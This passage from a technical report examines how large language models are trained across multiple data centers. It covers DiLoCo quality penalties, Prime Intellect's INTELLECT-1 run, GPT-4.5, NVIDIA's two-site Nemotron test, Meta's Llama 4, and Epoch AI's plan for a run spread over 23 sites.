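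*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) suggests that overlapping is riskier on its own than as part of the full method. It describes an attempt to reproduce only the overlap, without fragments or quantization, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. No code was available, so the researchers checked the details with the inventors of Streaming DiLoCo. With a five-step overlap and H = 100, the loss rose out of control after about 900 steps. With the original paper's settings, including H = 30, this happened after about 500 steps. The paper concludes that synchronizing the model in fragments is crucial to keeping training stable. This is consistent with the 2025 results, which used fragments throughout, but it means that engineers cannot treat the three changes as independent options.

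### What additional copies cost

In the 2023 experiments, more copies gave better models because each copy brought more data. But most developers want to know what happens when they divide a fixed amount of training among more sites. Charles, Teston and colleagues tested this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) by keeping the number of tokens constant for each model size. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies, tuned the settings for each combination, and synchronized every 30 steps. They then used the results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

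The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with data parallelism.

| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

Quality falls as the number of copies rises, but less so for larger models. At 10 billion parameters, two copies did slightly better than data parallelism, but a single copy with an outer optimizer did exactly as well as two. The gain therefore came from the outer optimizer, which a developer can also use at one site.

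Epoch AI estimates that going from one to eight copies reduces quality as much as training with 1.5 times less compute. It cites two tables in the paper by Charles and colleagues, one listing the losses and the other the prediction errors of the fitted formulas. The paper's main text does not give the figure of 1.5, but it is possible to derive it.

Charles and colleagues find that the loss of ordinary training falls with model size N as N^−0.0953. They train on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute C grows as N² and the loss falls as C^−0.0477. At 2.4 billion parameters, training with eight copies raises the loss by 1.1%. Undoing that rise takes about 1.011^(1/0.0477), or 1.25, times as much compute, spent on a larger model with proportionally more data. The same calculation gives about 1.4 times at 550 million parameters and 2.2 times at 35 million. Compared with a single copy that uses an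 outer optimizer, which is closer to Epoch AI's wording, eight copies need about 1.35 times as much compute at 2.4 billion parameters.

Charles and colleagues also fit one formula to all model sizes and numbers of copies, in which the loss grows in proportion to the number of copies raised to the power 0.0116. By that formula, eight copies need about 1.6 times the compute of one. The formula assumes the same percentage penalty for every model size, but the measured penalty varied with size. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 is therefore a fair average for the models in the study, but too high for the largest model trained with eight copies.

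The penalty may not keep shrinking as models get larger. Separate formulas for each number of copies predict that four copies will match data parallelism at around 4 billion parameters and eight copies at around 10 billion. But when Charles and colleagues trained models of those sizes, four copies were still 0.18% worse at 4 billion and 0.29% worse at 10 billion. The gap is tiny, equivalent to about 6% more compute, but it had stopped closing. In Streaming DiLoCo, the penalty also shrank with longer training. Using four copies raised the loss from 2.66 to 2.73 when training on 25 billion tokens, but only from 2.45 to 2.47 on 250 billion.

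The penalty also depends on H, the number of steps between exchanges. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that the loss rises as exchanges become rarer, though less so for larger models. The penalties above are for exchanges every 30 steps, which cut communication far less than the 500-step interval in the 2,000-fold example. A developer who wants both many copies and very rare exchanges should expect a larger penalty.

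Epoch AI extrapolates its estimate to 10,000 copies and gets six times the compute, though it calls this extrapolation naive. Extending the single formula from Charles and colleagues to the same number of copies gives nearly nine times. The experiments behind both figures used at most eight copies, so both are guesses about the order of magnitude. For a company with four campuses, the relevant penalty is the few percent measured with four copies. An internet run with thousands of contributors could reduce its penalty by grouping their machines into a few copies, but the machines in each group would then have to exchange data at every step.

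## INTELLECT-1, a model trained on three continents in 2024

In July 2024, Prime Intellect published a DiLoCo run and named its locations, which Google DeepMind had not done for its first experiments. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) describes an open-source version of the method and a test on four servers, one each in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Each server had eight NVIDIA H100 chips and was hosted by a different cloud company. Prime Intellect had a commercial interest in the result, having launched a platform for pooling computing power from around the world a week earlier, according to its announcement of the work (Prime Intellect, *OpenDiLoCo*, 2024).

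The model had 1.1 billion parameters. Each server trained on its own for 500 inner steps, or about 67.5 minutes, and then the servers took 300 seconds on average to synchronize, sending each number in 16 bits. Communication took about 6.9% of the time, or 300 of every 4,350 seconds. The servers also ran at slightly different speeds because their processors and memory differed, so the fastest had to wait for the others. Jaghouar and colleagues put compute utilization at 90 to 95%.

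The links between the servers carried 127 to 935 Mbit/s. Epoch AI's formula puts one exchange at 2 × 1.1 × 10⁹ × 16 bits, or about 35 Gbit, which would take 277 seconds at 127 Mbit/s. The slowest link could therefore account for nearly all of the 300 seconds.

To measure quality, Jaghouar and colleagues compared four ways of training the same model for 44,000 steps:

| Method | Compute | Perplexity |
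|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 11.85 |
| Data parallelism, batch 4 times as large | 4× | 10.52 |
| DiLoCo, 4 copies, exchange every 125 steps | 4× | 10.76 |
| DiLoCo, 4 copies, exchange every 500 steps | 4× | 11.14 |

The run across three countries used the 500-step interval, which gave the worse of the two DiLoCo results. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that this was because the batches were four times as large as in the earlier tests, so each copy processed four times as much text between exchanges. With exchanges every 125 steps, the gap to data parallelism was small but not zero. *INTELLECT-1 Release*, a forum commentary on GreaterWrong, estimates from the published curves that DiLoCo needed about 20% more compute to reach the same perplexity.

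In tests on a 150-million-parameter model, the length of the run mattered too. After 88,000 steps, eight copies had nearly caught up with data parallelism, at 13.73 against 13.68, but they did significantly worse in a run half as long. For this reason, the abstract of the workshop version, also called *OpenDiLoCo*, says that DiLoCo is "not necessarily" a replacement for data parallelism. It also gives the number of countries as four, but the published list of locations contains only three.

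### Ten times as many parameters

In October 2024, Prime Intellect invited the public to help train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. The launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, refers to a remark by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that nobody had yet efficiently trained a model of that size on machines around the world.

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the run. Pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from a large body of raw text, lasted from October 10 to November 22, 2024, and covered 1 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that it took 6 × 10²² FLOP. At its largest, the run used 14 nodes (servers with eight H100s each), or 112 GPUs. The nodes were in up to eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia. According to the technical report, the run involved five countries and 30 compute contributors.

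The model has the same design as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but with more layers. Prime Intellect could not know in advance how much computing power people would contribute, so its engineers chose a training schedule without a fixed end. They held the learning rate (the step size) constant after a short warm-up and could begin the final phase whenever they had enough tokens. In that phase, which began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, they lowered the learning rate and raised the share of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, from 55% to 80% of the data.

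### One round of the run

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo between nodes and ordinary methods within them. At ten bytes per parameter, training the model takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, but an H100 has only 80. Each of the eight GPUs in a node therefore stored a slice of the weights and exchanged data with the others over the node's fast internal links.

Each node trained alone for 100 inner steps, about 38 minutes. It then computed the difference between its old and new weights in the server's main memory, which left the GPUs' memory free for training. Jaghouar and colleagues, who had tested intervals of 500 steps on smaller models, call 100 steps conservative.

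The nodes sent the differences in 8 bits per number instead of 32. For each block of numbers, the software computes the mean and standard deviation, and divides the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 equal buckets. It sends each number's bucket index, which the receiver replaces with the average value of that bucket. The formula from the previous section, H × 32 / b, gives 100 × 32 / 8 = 400 times less traffic than data parallelism, the figure that Prime Intellect reports.

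Repeatedly adding rounded numbers would accumulate errors, so each node converted the numbers it received back to 32 bits, added its own, and compressed the sum again before passing it on. The standard software was too slow for this on a 4 Gbit/s connection, so the engineers wrote their own, which compressed the numbers more than 60 times as fast.

### Finding the fastest ring

The nodes combined their updates in a ring. Each node divided its update into as many pieces as there were nodes and passed pieces to its neighbor, which added its own numbers and passed them on. Once the pieces included every node's contribution, they traveled around the ring again so that every node got the whole result. All the nodes sent at the same time, and a node couldn't pass on a piece before it had arrived, so the slowest link limited the speed of the whole exchange.

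This makes the order of the nodes important. Suppose that nodes A and B are in the United States, C is in Europe and D is in Asia, with these bandwidths in Gbit/s:

| Link | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Four nodes can form three different rings. The rings A–B–C–D and A–C–B–D both use the link between A and D, which limits them to 0.3. The ring A–B–D–C avoids that link, and its slowest connection runs at 0.5, so the exchange takes about 40% less time.

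There are about 3.1 billion ways to connect 14 nodes in a ring. Prime Intellect ran a background program that measured the bandwidth between nodes and looked for the ring whose slowest link was fastest, a variant of the traveling salesperson problem. The measurements had to continue throughout the run because a fast connection could suddenly become slow for no apparent reason, as happened repeatedly in the first few days.

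The connections ran through a virtual private network, which gives distant machines private addresses as if they shared one local network. The communication software required this, but Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that the network had become a bottleneck, especially between continents. In a ring of 14, each node sends about 19 gigabytes per exchange, so the global setup's median synchronization time of 469 seconds implies an average rate of about 0.3 Gbit/s. Jaghouar and colleagues put the available bandwidth at 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s, which suggests how much the network slowed the exchange.

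### Nodes that join and leave

The run grew from four nodes to 14, though the number rose and fell during training. DiLoCo suits such changes because every node has a full copy of the model and the averaging works with any number of nodes.

A new node first had to copy the current weights and optimizer state from a node already in the run. According to the launch announcement, the other nodes would keep training during the transfer, and the new node would skip the current inner steps and contribute an update of zero at the next synchronization. This worked, but the error on new nodes jumped slightly in their first steps, so the engineers paused the whole run during each transfer instead. Each pause lasted 30 to 60 minutes, which they considered acceptable because new nodes arrived only every few days.

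To detect departures, every node sent a signal every two seconds to a central store of key data, and the system removed any node that sent no signal for six seconds. A node that left on purpose, or had time to react before a crash, first sent a message that it was leaving. If a node failed during a synchronization, the others tried again without it.

The system could handle single nodes leaving, but when four of 12 nodes dropped out suddenly, training became unstable and Prime Intellect went back to a saved checkpoint. Jaghouar and colleagues consider such large failures rare. However, a run that rents several nodes from the same cloud company could lose all of them in one outage. This run had 14 nodes in eight data centers, so some data centers must have held more than one.

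### What distance cost

Jaghouar and colleagues compared the run's efficiency when its nodes were only in the United States, in the United States and Europe, and on all three continents. The last column shows what share of their peak speed the GPUs reached.

| Nodes in | 100 inner steps | Median synchronization | Compute utilization | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node, no exchange | 38 min | none | 100% | 43.3% |
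| United States | 38 min | 103 s | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 38 min | 382 s | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 38 min | 469 s | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The utilization figures follow from the two time columns. For the global setup, 38 minutes is 2,280 seconds, so the share of time spent communicating is

469 / (2,280 + 469) = 17%

and the remaining 83% is training. The same calculation gives 4.3% communication within the United States and 14.4% across the Atlantic. Adding Europe lowered utilization by about ten percentage points, while adding Asia as well lowered it by fewer than three. With a ring, this is plausible: once one slow link sets the pace, another of similar speed costs little.

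Prime Intellect has published several other figures for the same quantities, which do not all agree:

| Source | Time per synchronization | Share of time communicating |
|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement | under 1 minute | 1 to 2% |
| Technical report, introduction | about 1 to 7 minutes | not given |
| Technical report, description of the setup | average 2 minutes (US), 10 minutes (global) | 2 to 10% |
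| Technical report, results table | median 103 s (US), 469 s (global) | 4.3 to 17% |

The launch announcement came before the run, so its figures, including a promised utilization of 98%, were forecasts or came from smaller tests. The global average synchronization time of 10 minutes is compatible with a median of just under 8, because some synchronizations took about twice as long as the median and raised the average. But the claim of "2-10%" conflicts with the averages in the same passage, since 10 minutes of communication after 38 minutes of training is 21% of the total time.

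The results table has the most reliable figures. Its times, utilization and chip speeds are consistent with each other, and Prime Intellect's release announcement, *INTELLECT-1 Release*, uses the same medians. The text of the technical report gives the global chip speed as 36.2% of peak instead of 36.0%, which makes no practical difference.

### The days between the rounds

If step 74,700 was 80% of the way through the run, the whole run had about 93,400 steps. At 38 minutes per 100 steps, those steps took 24.6 days. Jaghouar and colleagues say that the run took 42 days, although their dates are 43 days apart. The nodes therefore spent a little under 60% of the elapsed time on training steps, even though utilization was 83%.

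Communication explains only part of the difference. Even if each of the roughly 930 synchronizations had taken 469 seconds, together they would have taken about five days. Saving a checkpoint to disk took 60 seconds, so doing it after every round would add less than a day. About 12 days remain. Pauses for new nodes, the return to a checkpoint after the loss of four nodes and unstable connections at the start must account for some of that time, but Prime Intellect has not published a breakdown. Google's figure of 97% goodput for its largest Gemini Ultra job is the fairer comparison for the 60%, although Google ran its own machines and Prime Intellect was testing new software on rented ones.

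The step count also gives an estimate of the run's usual size. The model's configuration lists a batch of 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens. If that is the batch for each node, which would match the reported chip speed, a node processed about 1.05 million tokens per step. Training on 1 trillion tokens in 93,400 steps would then take an average of about ten nodes, or 80 GPUs. The 112 GPUs in Prime Intellect's announcements were the peak.

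### What the benchmarks measure

Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with open models of similar size trained at one site. The table shows some of the scores, in percent, from the model's information page, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* (2024). MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, ARC-Challenge of school science questions, and GSM8K of math word problems for children.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
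|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 37.5 | 52.1 | 72.3 | 8.1 |
| MPT-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 26.8 | 46.7 | 77.4 | 8.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 50.4 | 78.2 | 9.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9 | 56.1 | 81.1 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 300 billion | 26.5 | 40.6 | 68.8 | 4.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.3 | 54.1 | 78.6 | 13.5 |

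INTELLECT-1 was slightly better than LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from early 2023, on exam and science questions, and worse on HellaSwag and math. LLaMA-13B, which is 30% larger and was trained on as many tokens, beat it on all four tests. Only Pythia-12B did worse on HellaSwag. Prime Intellect also reports scores on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but every model in the comparison scored between 23 and 27%. Guessing gives 25%, so these scores don't help compare the models.

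Jaghouar and colleagues call these results "strong evidence" that DiLoCo works at 10 billion parameters. The results do show that a run with long gaps between exchanges, unreliable connections and a changing set of machines can produce a normal working model. But the comparison can't isolate how much DiLoCo reduced quality, because the models also differ in size and training data. INTELLECT-1 learned mostly from educational web pages, which probably helped on exam questions and could have hidden a loss from DiLoCo. Its low HellaSwag score might be due to the same data or to DiLoCo.

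A second 10-billion-parameter run at one site, with the same data and number of steps, would have shown how much distributed training hurt the model, but it would have roughly doubled the compute. The GreaterWrong commentary also objects that without such a baseline, the model "doesn't help with understanding how training efficiency depends on scale". INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 copies and exchanged data less than a third as often as the four-copy run of the same size by Charles and colleagues, so its penalty from distributed training was probably larger than the small penalty they measured.

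Kryś and colleagues write that models from such runs underperform others of similar size, but that it is unclear how much of this is due to the method, since the developers mainly wanted to show that global training was feasible. Epoch AI instead compares INTELLECT-1 with a model that took about as much compute at about the same time, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B. It estimates that INTELLECT-1 scores about 98 on its index of general capability, similar to the Qwen model, and takes this as a sign that the loss of quality is modest. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the Qwen model specializes in programming.

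Prime Intellect also released INTELLECT-1-Instruct, a version that follows instructions. It scored much higher than the base model, with 49.9 on MMLU and 38.6 on GSM8K. These gains came after the globally distributed phase, when engineers from Prime Intellect and Arcee AI trained the model further in 16 runs on example answers and eight on human preferences, and merged the best candidates. They also used the outputs of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, a far more capable model, so the Instruct scores are even weaker evidence about DiLoCo than the base model's.

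### Thirty contributors and five unnamed countries

Kryś and colleagues classify INTELLECT-1 as decentralized training because it had many contributors in many locations. Many of these contributors probably did not use their own machines. Under Prime Intellect's instructions, *Rent & Contribute Compute*, people contributed by renting a server with eight H100s on the company's platform and selecting a ready-made software image for the run. Contributing one's own hardware was listed as "coming soon".

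A person in Brazil could therefore have paid for a server in Finland. The contributor's home country would not show where the chips were, and the cloud company would operate them. The technical report calls the 30 "compute providers" in one place and "compute sponsors" in another, and the second term fits the rental system better. Some of the companies may have supplied their own servers under a separate arrangement.

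Prime Intellect also kept central control of the run. It chose the data and the model, wrote the software and ran the platform, and every node reported to the central store. Because it controlled the software, it could more easily trust the work of strangers. The technical report describes ways to handle crashed nodes but no method for detecting dishonest ones.

Neither published list of contributors has 30 entries. The technical report names 26, and the model's information page lists 28, including Prime Intellect. Hugging Face, Arcee AI and the research firm SemiAnalysis appear on both, but most of the other entries are screen names without locations.

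Jaghouar and colleagues do not name the five countries either. Their world map of the nodes shows the ring running from the United States to Europe, then to Asia and back to the United States. They do not state what share of the work each country or continent did. A graph shows how many nodes were active at each step but does not separate them by location.

During the run, Prime Intellect also had a public dashboard, which The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* describes as showing training progress, performance, a ranking of participants and a map of locations. Such a ranking credits whoever paid for a node, so it doesn't show which country the node was in. Neither The Decoder nor Prime Intellect's instructions mentions totals by country or a record of when each location was connected.

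It is also unknown how long the three continents trained together. The figures of 14 nodes, eight data centers and five countries are maximums, and Prime Intellect does not say that they were all reached at the same time. The median of 469 seconds shows that the global setup ran for some of the 930 rounds, but that could be 20 or several hundred. Dividing INTELLECT-1's compute among countries would require the platform's rental records.

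## GPT-4.5 and the networks other large developers built between sites, 2024 to 2026

Prime Intellect had to work around slow public connections between its nodes. Large companies can pay for fast private links, so they can keep training synchronous, with machines exchanging results at every update. But they publish far less about which machines took part in their runs. Much of the public evidence concerns campuses and cables that could support a multi-site run, and only a few sources describe actual runs.

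### What OpenAI has said about GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5*, lists the hardware as "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", in the plural. OpenAI later published a recorded conversation among team members about the run, parts of which Lockwood transcribed in his notes, *GPT 4.5*. In it, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explains that the run needed more compute than any one cluster could offer: "We had to go to multicluster training." The team also had to change the software it had used for GPT-4. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on the same recording, also lists multicluster training among the changes the model required.

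A data center site can hold several clusters. Google's Thomas Kurian, for example, described the Gemini Ultra run as using several sites with several clusters in each. Tootoonchian's words could therefore describe two clusters in neighboring halls or in different states. Kryś and colleagues go further and list GPT-4.5 among the models trained across several data centers.

Patel and colleagues reported in September 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft planned to connect very large campuses across the United States and train on them together, but the report did not mention GPT-4.5. OpenAI engineers have also written about training jobs that fill several data centers on the same electricity grid. Those data centers could be far apart, since the grid that serves the eastern United States extends for more than 2,000 km and into Canada. OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-4.5 used several clusters, but the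 number of sites, their locations and the distances between them remain unknown.

Tootoonchian said that OpenAI would first need better fault tolerance to increase scale another tenfold, and that GPT-4.5 was at the limit of what the team could manage with its earlier software. The participants also discussed whether anyone would ever train on 10 million GPUs at once. One expected such a run to be "semi-synchronous", with not all parts of the system communicating with each other.

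### NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn

In 2025, NVIDIA published a comparison of training its 340-billion-parameter language model, Nemotron-4 340B, at one site and at two. For the baseline, NVIDIA used 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Chicago. It then split the same number of GPUs evenly between Chicago and another Oracle data center in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away.

NVIDIA kept tensor parallelism and similar methods inside each data center. The two sites combined their gradients by a method called hierarchical all-reduce, which has three steps:

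1. Within each site, the GPUs add up their gradients. Each GPU ends up with the site's total for one part of the gradient.
2. Each GPU exchanges its part with its counterpart at the other site, and both add the two totals.
3. Within each site, the GPUs share the finished parts, so that every GPU has the whole result.

Suppose each site has two GPUs and the gradient has two numbers. A dash marks a number the GPU does not hold at that point.

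| | Chicago, GPU 1 | Chicago, GPU 2 | Ashburn, GPU 3 | Ashburn, GPU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | 1, 5 | 3, 7 | 2, 4 | 6, 8 |
| After step 1 | 4, – | –, 12 | 8, – | –, 12 |
| After step 2 | 12, – | –, 24 | 12, – | –, 24 |
| After step 3 | 12, 24 | 12, 24 | 12, 24 | 12, 24 |

Dividing by four gives an average gradient of 3 and 6, the same as a single site would have calculated. Each site sent two numbers over the long link, instead of the four it would have sent if every GPU had sent its own gradient. With 100 GPUs holding copies at each site, this method would send a hundredth as much data.

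NVIDIA also sent the gradients in chunks while the GPUs were still computing, which kept much of the transfer time from slowing training. Each site kept its own copy of the optimizer's statistics, so these never had to cross the link.

NVIDIA reports that the two sites together reached over 96% of the speed of the single site. The GPUs achieved 49% of their peak speed across two sites, compared with 51% at one. In INTELLECT-1, the nodes within the United States lost about as much time to communication, but they exchanged data only once every 100 steps, while NVIDIA's sites did so at every step. NVIDIA does not give the capacity of the link, which must have been very large. If the gradients took up 16 bits per number, one exchange would have occupied a 10 Gbit/s connection for about nine minutes.

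A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to Ashburn and back. The cities are roughly 1,000 km apart, and light needs only 10 milliseconds for a round trip through that length of fiber. The signal took longer because cables rarely follow a straight line and equipment along the way adds delay.

NVIDIA measured only speed. It does not report the quality of the model, which synchronous data parallelism should not affect, or how long the two-site run lasted. The test is strong evidence that two distant sites can work almost as one for a while, but weaker evidence about a run of several months, in which the link would also have to survive construction work, outages and failing equipment. The number of GPUs is also slightly uncertain, since NVIDIA lists 375 servers with eight GPUs each, which makes 3,000 and not 3,072.

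### Llama 4 in several of Meta's buildings

Meta has described a much larger run over much shorter distances. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from Meta and Harvard, reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, then used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for Llama 4. According to the paper, Meta has since continued to run training jobs of this size across buildings.

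Meta likewise confines methods such as tensor parallelism to one zone of a building. Pipeline parallelism connects the zones, and data parallelism connects the buildings. Only 11.3% of traffic passes between buildings. The links between buildings can carry a third to an eighth of what the machines inside could send if they all transmitted at once. Engineers call this oversubscription.

The paper doesn't name the campus, but its delay figures limit how far apart the buildings can be. Between buildings, 99% of the traffic arrived within 85 microseconds. Light travels about 17 km through fiber in that time, so the cable could be no longer than that. Within a building, 99% of the traffic arrived within 40 microseconds, so much of the delay probably came from equipment and queues, and the buildings may have been less than 10 km apart. Llama 4 was therefore trained in several buildings in one area,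 although Li and colleagues sometimes call these buildings data centers.

### A Huawei-based test over 120 km

In *GeoPipe*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications tested training on 64 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in three data center regions, with links that carried 3.2 Tbit/s in total over 120 km. They give three reasons for training this way: electricity is limited at any one site, a cloud company's unused chips are often scattered over several regions, and a customer with confidential data may want to keep the first and last layers of a model on its own premises.

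The test used pipeline parallelism, so each region held some of the model's layers. In the usual schedule, a machine can start the forward pass of a new microbatch only after finishing the backward pass of an earlier one. That backward pass needs gradients from the next machine, and if they come from another data center, the first machine sits idle while it waits for them. Dai and colleagues call this idle time a bubble.

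Their remedy is to let the machine before the slow link complete a few more forward passes at the start, so that it always has work in hand. The delay that this hides is

T(hidden) = ΔN × (T(forward) + T(backward)) / 2

where ΔN is the number of extra forward passes. If a forward and a backward pass take 10 milliseconds each and the link causes a delay of 20 milliseconds, two extra passes hide all of it. The cost is memory, because the chips have to store the intermediate results of every microbatch in progress.

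In the best case, the new schedule reduced the share of idle time by 79% and the time per update by about 9%. If both figures come from the same configuration, the chips were idle about 11% of the time under the usual schedule and about 2% under the new one. Dai and colleagues measured the speed of a testbed and did not train a finished model. They used 64 chips, about one fiftieth of the number in NVIDIA's test.

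Chinese developers have more reason than American ones to combine sites, because their largest data centers are smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page puts the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site by that measure at the time. This doesn't show that anyone in China has carried out a large multi-site run.

### What developers have said about their 2026 models

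OpenAI's most specific recent statement, *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), is about the networks inside its data centers. It describes a protocol called MRC, which sends the pieces of each transfer along hundreds of paths at once and avoids a broken path within microseconds. OpenAI uses MRC in all its largest supercomputers with NVIDIA's GB200 chips, including the site in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. It says it trains frontier models on these machines.

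MRC is meant to make very large single clusters more reliable. It lets OpenAI connect about 131,000 GPUs with only two layers of switches. While a recent model was training, engineers restarted four important switches without coordinating with the people running the job. OpenAI does not state in this document that any run used Abilene and Fairwater together, and its account is also consistent with the two sites training different models.

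The website CalcSnippets, a secondary source, reports that OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. If its report is accurate, one of OpenAI's main models of 2026 was trained on a single campus. However, the newsletter article *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more* describes Abilene as a set of eight data centers, so a run that filled the campus would count as using eight data centers by that definition and one by most others.

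Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Anthropic, like Google and OpenAI, was already carrying out plans to expand training from one site to several campuses. A year later, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, Amazon said it had reserved all the power at its new site in Indiana for Anthropic to train Claude. Amazon's statement is unusual in linking a specific site to training, but it does not specify a version of Claude.

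A list of data centers cannot fill this gap, because owners and users often differ. In a table from June 2026, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of six sites owned by three other companies: Amazon, Fluidstack and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). One of these sites is Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI also uses for itself and for the software company Cursor, so the owner's name does not show whose model the chips there are training. All six sites are in the United States, so a run that combined any of them would have stayed in one country.

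### Fairwater and the network behind it

Microsoft has two campuses called Fairwater, one in Wisconsin and one near Atlanta, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as the users of both. The usual measure for comparing sites with different chips is the H100 equivalent, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI puts Wisconsin at about 450,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026 and Atlanta at about 370,000 in February, and forecasts 740,000 for Atlanta by mid-June.

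The two campuses are roughly 1,000 km apart in a straight line, about as far apart as the two sites in NVIDIA's test. Microsoft has said it is building a network between its AI data centers so that customers can train one model in several regions. Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, claimed in 2025 that this network carries up to 400 Tbit/s and can combine AI data centers "around the world".

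That capacity would be enough for current models. Llama 4 Behemoth, a Meta model with 2 trillion parameters, is the largest model whose training Epoch AI knows in detail. At 16 bits per number, its gradient is 32 Tbit, which 400 Tbit/s would carry in 0.08 seconds. But Guthrie's figure is a maximum, and Microsoft may have meant the total for the whole network, which all its customers share. Neither his remark nor the location of the campuses shows that OpenAI or Microsoft has trained a model on both Fairwaters at once. When he refers to data centers around the world, he likewise claims only that a cross-border run is possible.

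### Meta's next step, from buildings to regions

Li and colleagues describe training across regions as Meta's next goal. They expect future models to need millions of GPUs, and they argue that no single location can get enough electricity to run even hundreds of thousands of them synchronously. Some of Meta's regions would be more than 200 km apart, with delays of up to several milliseconds.

To prepare for this, they connected separate clusters of H100 chips through spools of up to 500 km of fiber, which reproduce the delay of a long cable at a single site. They also disabled some of the links to imitate limited bandwidth, and used simulations to study systems of 100,000 GPUs. The best settings they found made training up to 65% faster than Meta's existing configuration and up to 38% faster than the best previous method. The 65% gain suggests that a system that works between neighboring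 buildings can be badly suited to longer distances.

A main decision is which kind of parallelism to use over the long link. Li and colleagues find that data parallelism usually suits dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Adding experts lengthens the gradient that data parallelism sends, which has a number for every weight, but does not change the size of the activations that a pipeline sends. With enough experts, pipeline parallelism therefore sends less data. The finding about dense models casts some doubt on the choice by Dai and colleagues to use a pipeline for Llama 2, a dense model, since they did not test data parallelism.

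Li and colleagues consider only lossless methods, which leave the result of training unchanged, because they do not want to interfere with the people who design and debug the models. That excludes DiLoCo and compressed gradients. A company that can lay its own fiber may prefer paying for the cable to accepting the extra uncertainty of a low-communication method.

### Ten gigawatts from 23 power plants

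Epoch AI's plan for 23 sites and 4,800 km of fiber is the most detailed public argument that distance would not prevent a very large run. The plan divides training among sites because developers may want 10-gigawatt training clusters by 2030, and utilities struggle to promise even half of that power in one place. Ten gigawatts is about the total power capacity of all NVIDIA AI chips at the end of 2024.

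Many gas power plants, however, run only when demand peaks. One example from Epoch AI is Rock Springs in Maryland, which has about 800 megawatts to spare and generates 2% of the electricity it could in a year. Epoch AI lists 23 such plants between Illinois, New Jersey and Georgia, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together they have 10,031 megawatts to spare, and the plan uses nearly all of it. In two pairs, the plants are about a kilometer apart or less, so the 23 plants are in 21 separate places.

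With 10 gigawatts, a developer could run about 3.7 million GPUs, which would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 30% of peak speed. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical run that uses them to train a mixture-of-experts model on 2,000 trillion tokens. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each token uses 4 trillion of them. The rule of thumb of six operations per token for each parameter used gives nearly the same total, 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

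The sites would use ordinary data parallelism, and Epoch AI's target is for each exchange to take at most 5% as long as the computation.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Computing time per update | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 s |
| Signal delay in fiber | 4,800 km × 5 µs | 24 ms |
| Delay in switches | 23 sites × 28 µs | 0.6 ms |
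| Size of the gradient | 72 trillion × 16 bits | 1.15 Pbit |
| Time to send it | 1.15 Pbit ÷ 6 Pbit/s | 192 ms |
| Total exchange | 24 + 0.6 + 192 ms | 217 ms, or 4.5% of 4.8 s |

The smallest site would have enough network ports for about 44 Pbit/s, so its machines could feed two links of 6 Pbit/s. The 4.5% is a worst case because it assumes the chips stop computing during the exchange. Google, Meta and NVIDIA all overlap computing with the exchange.

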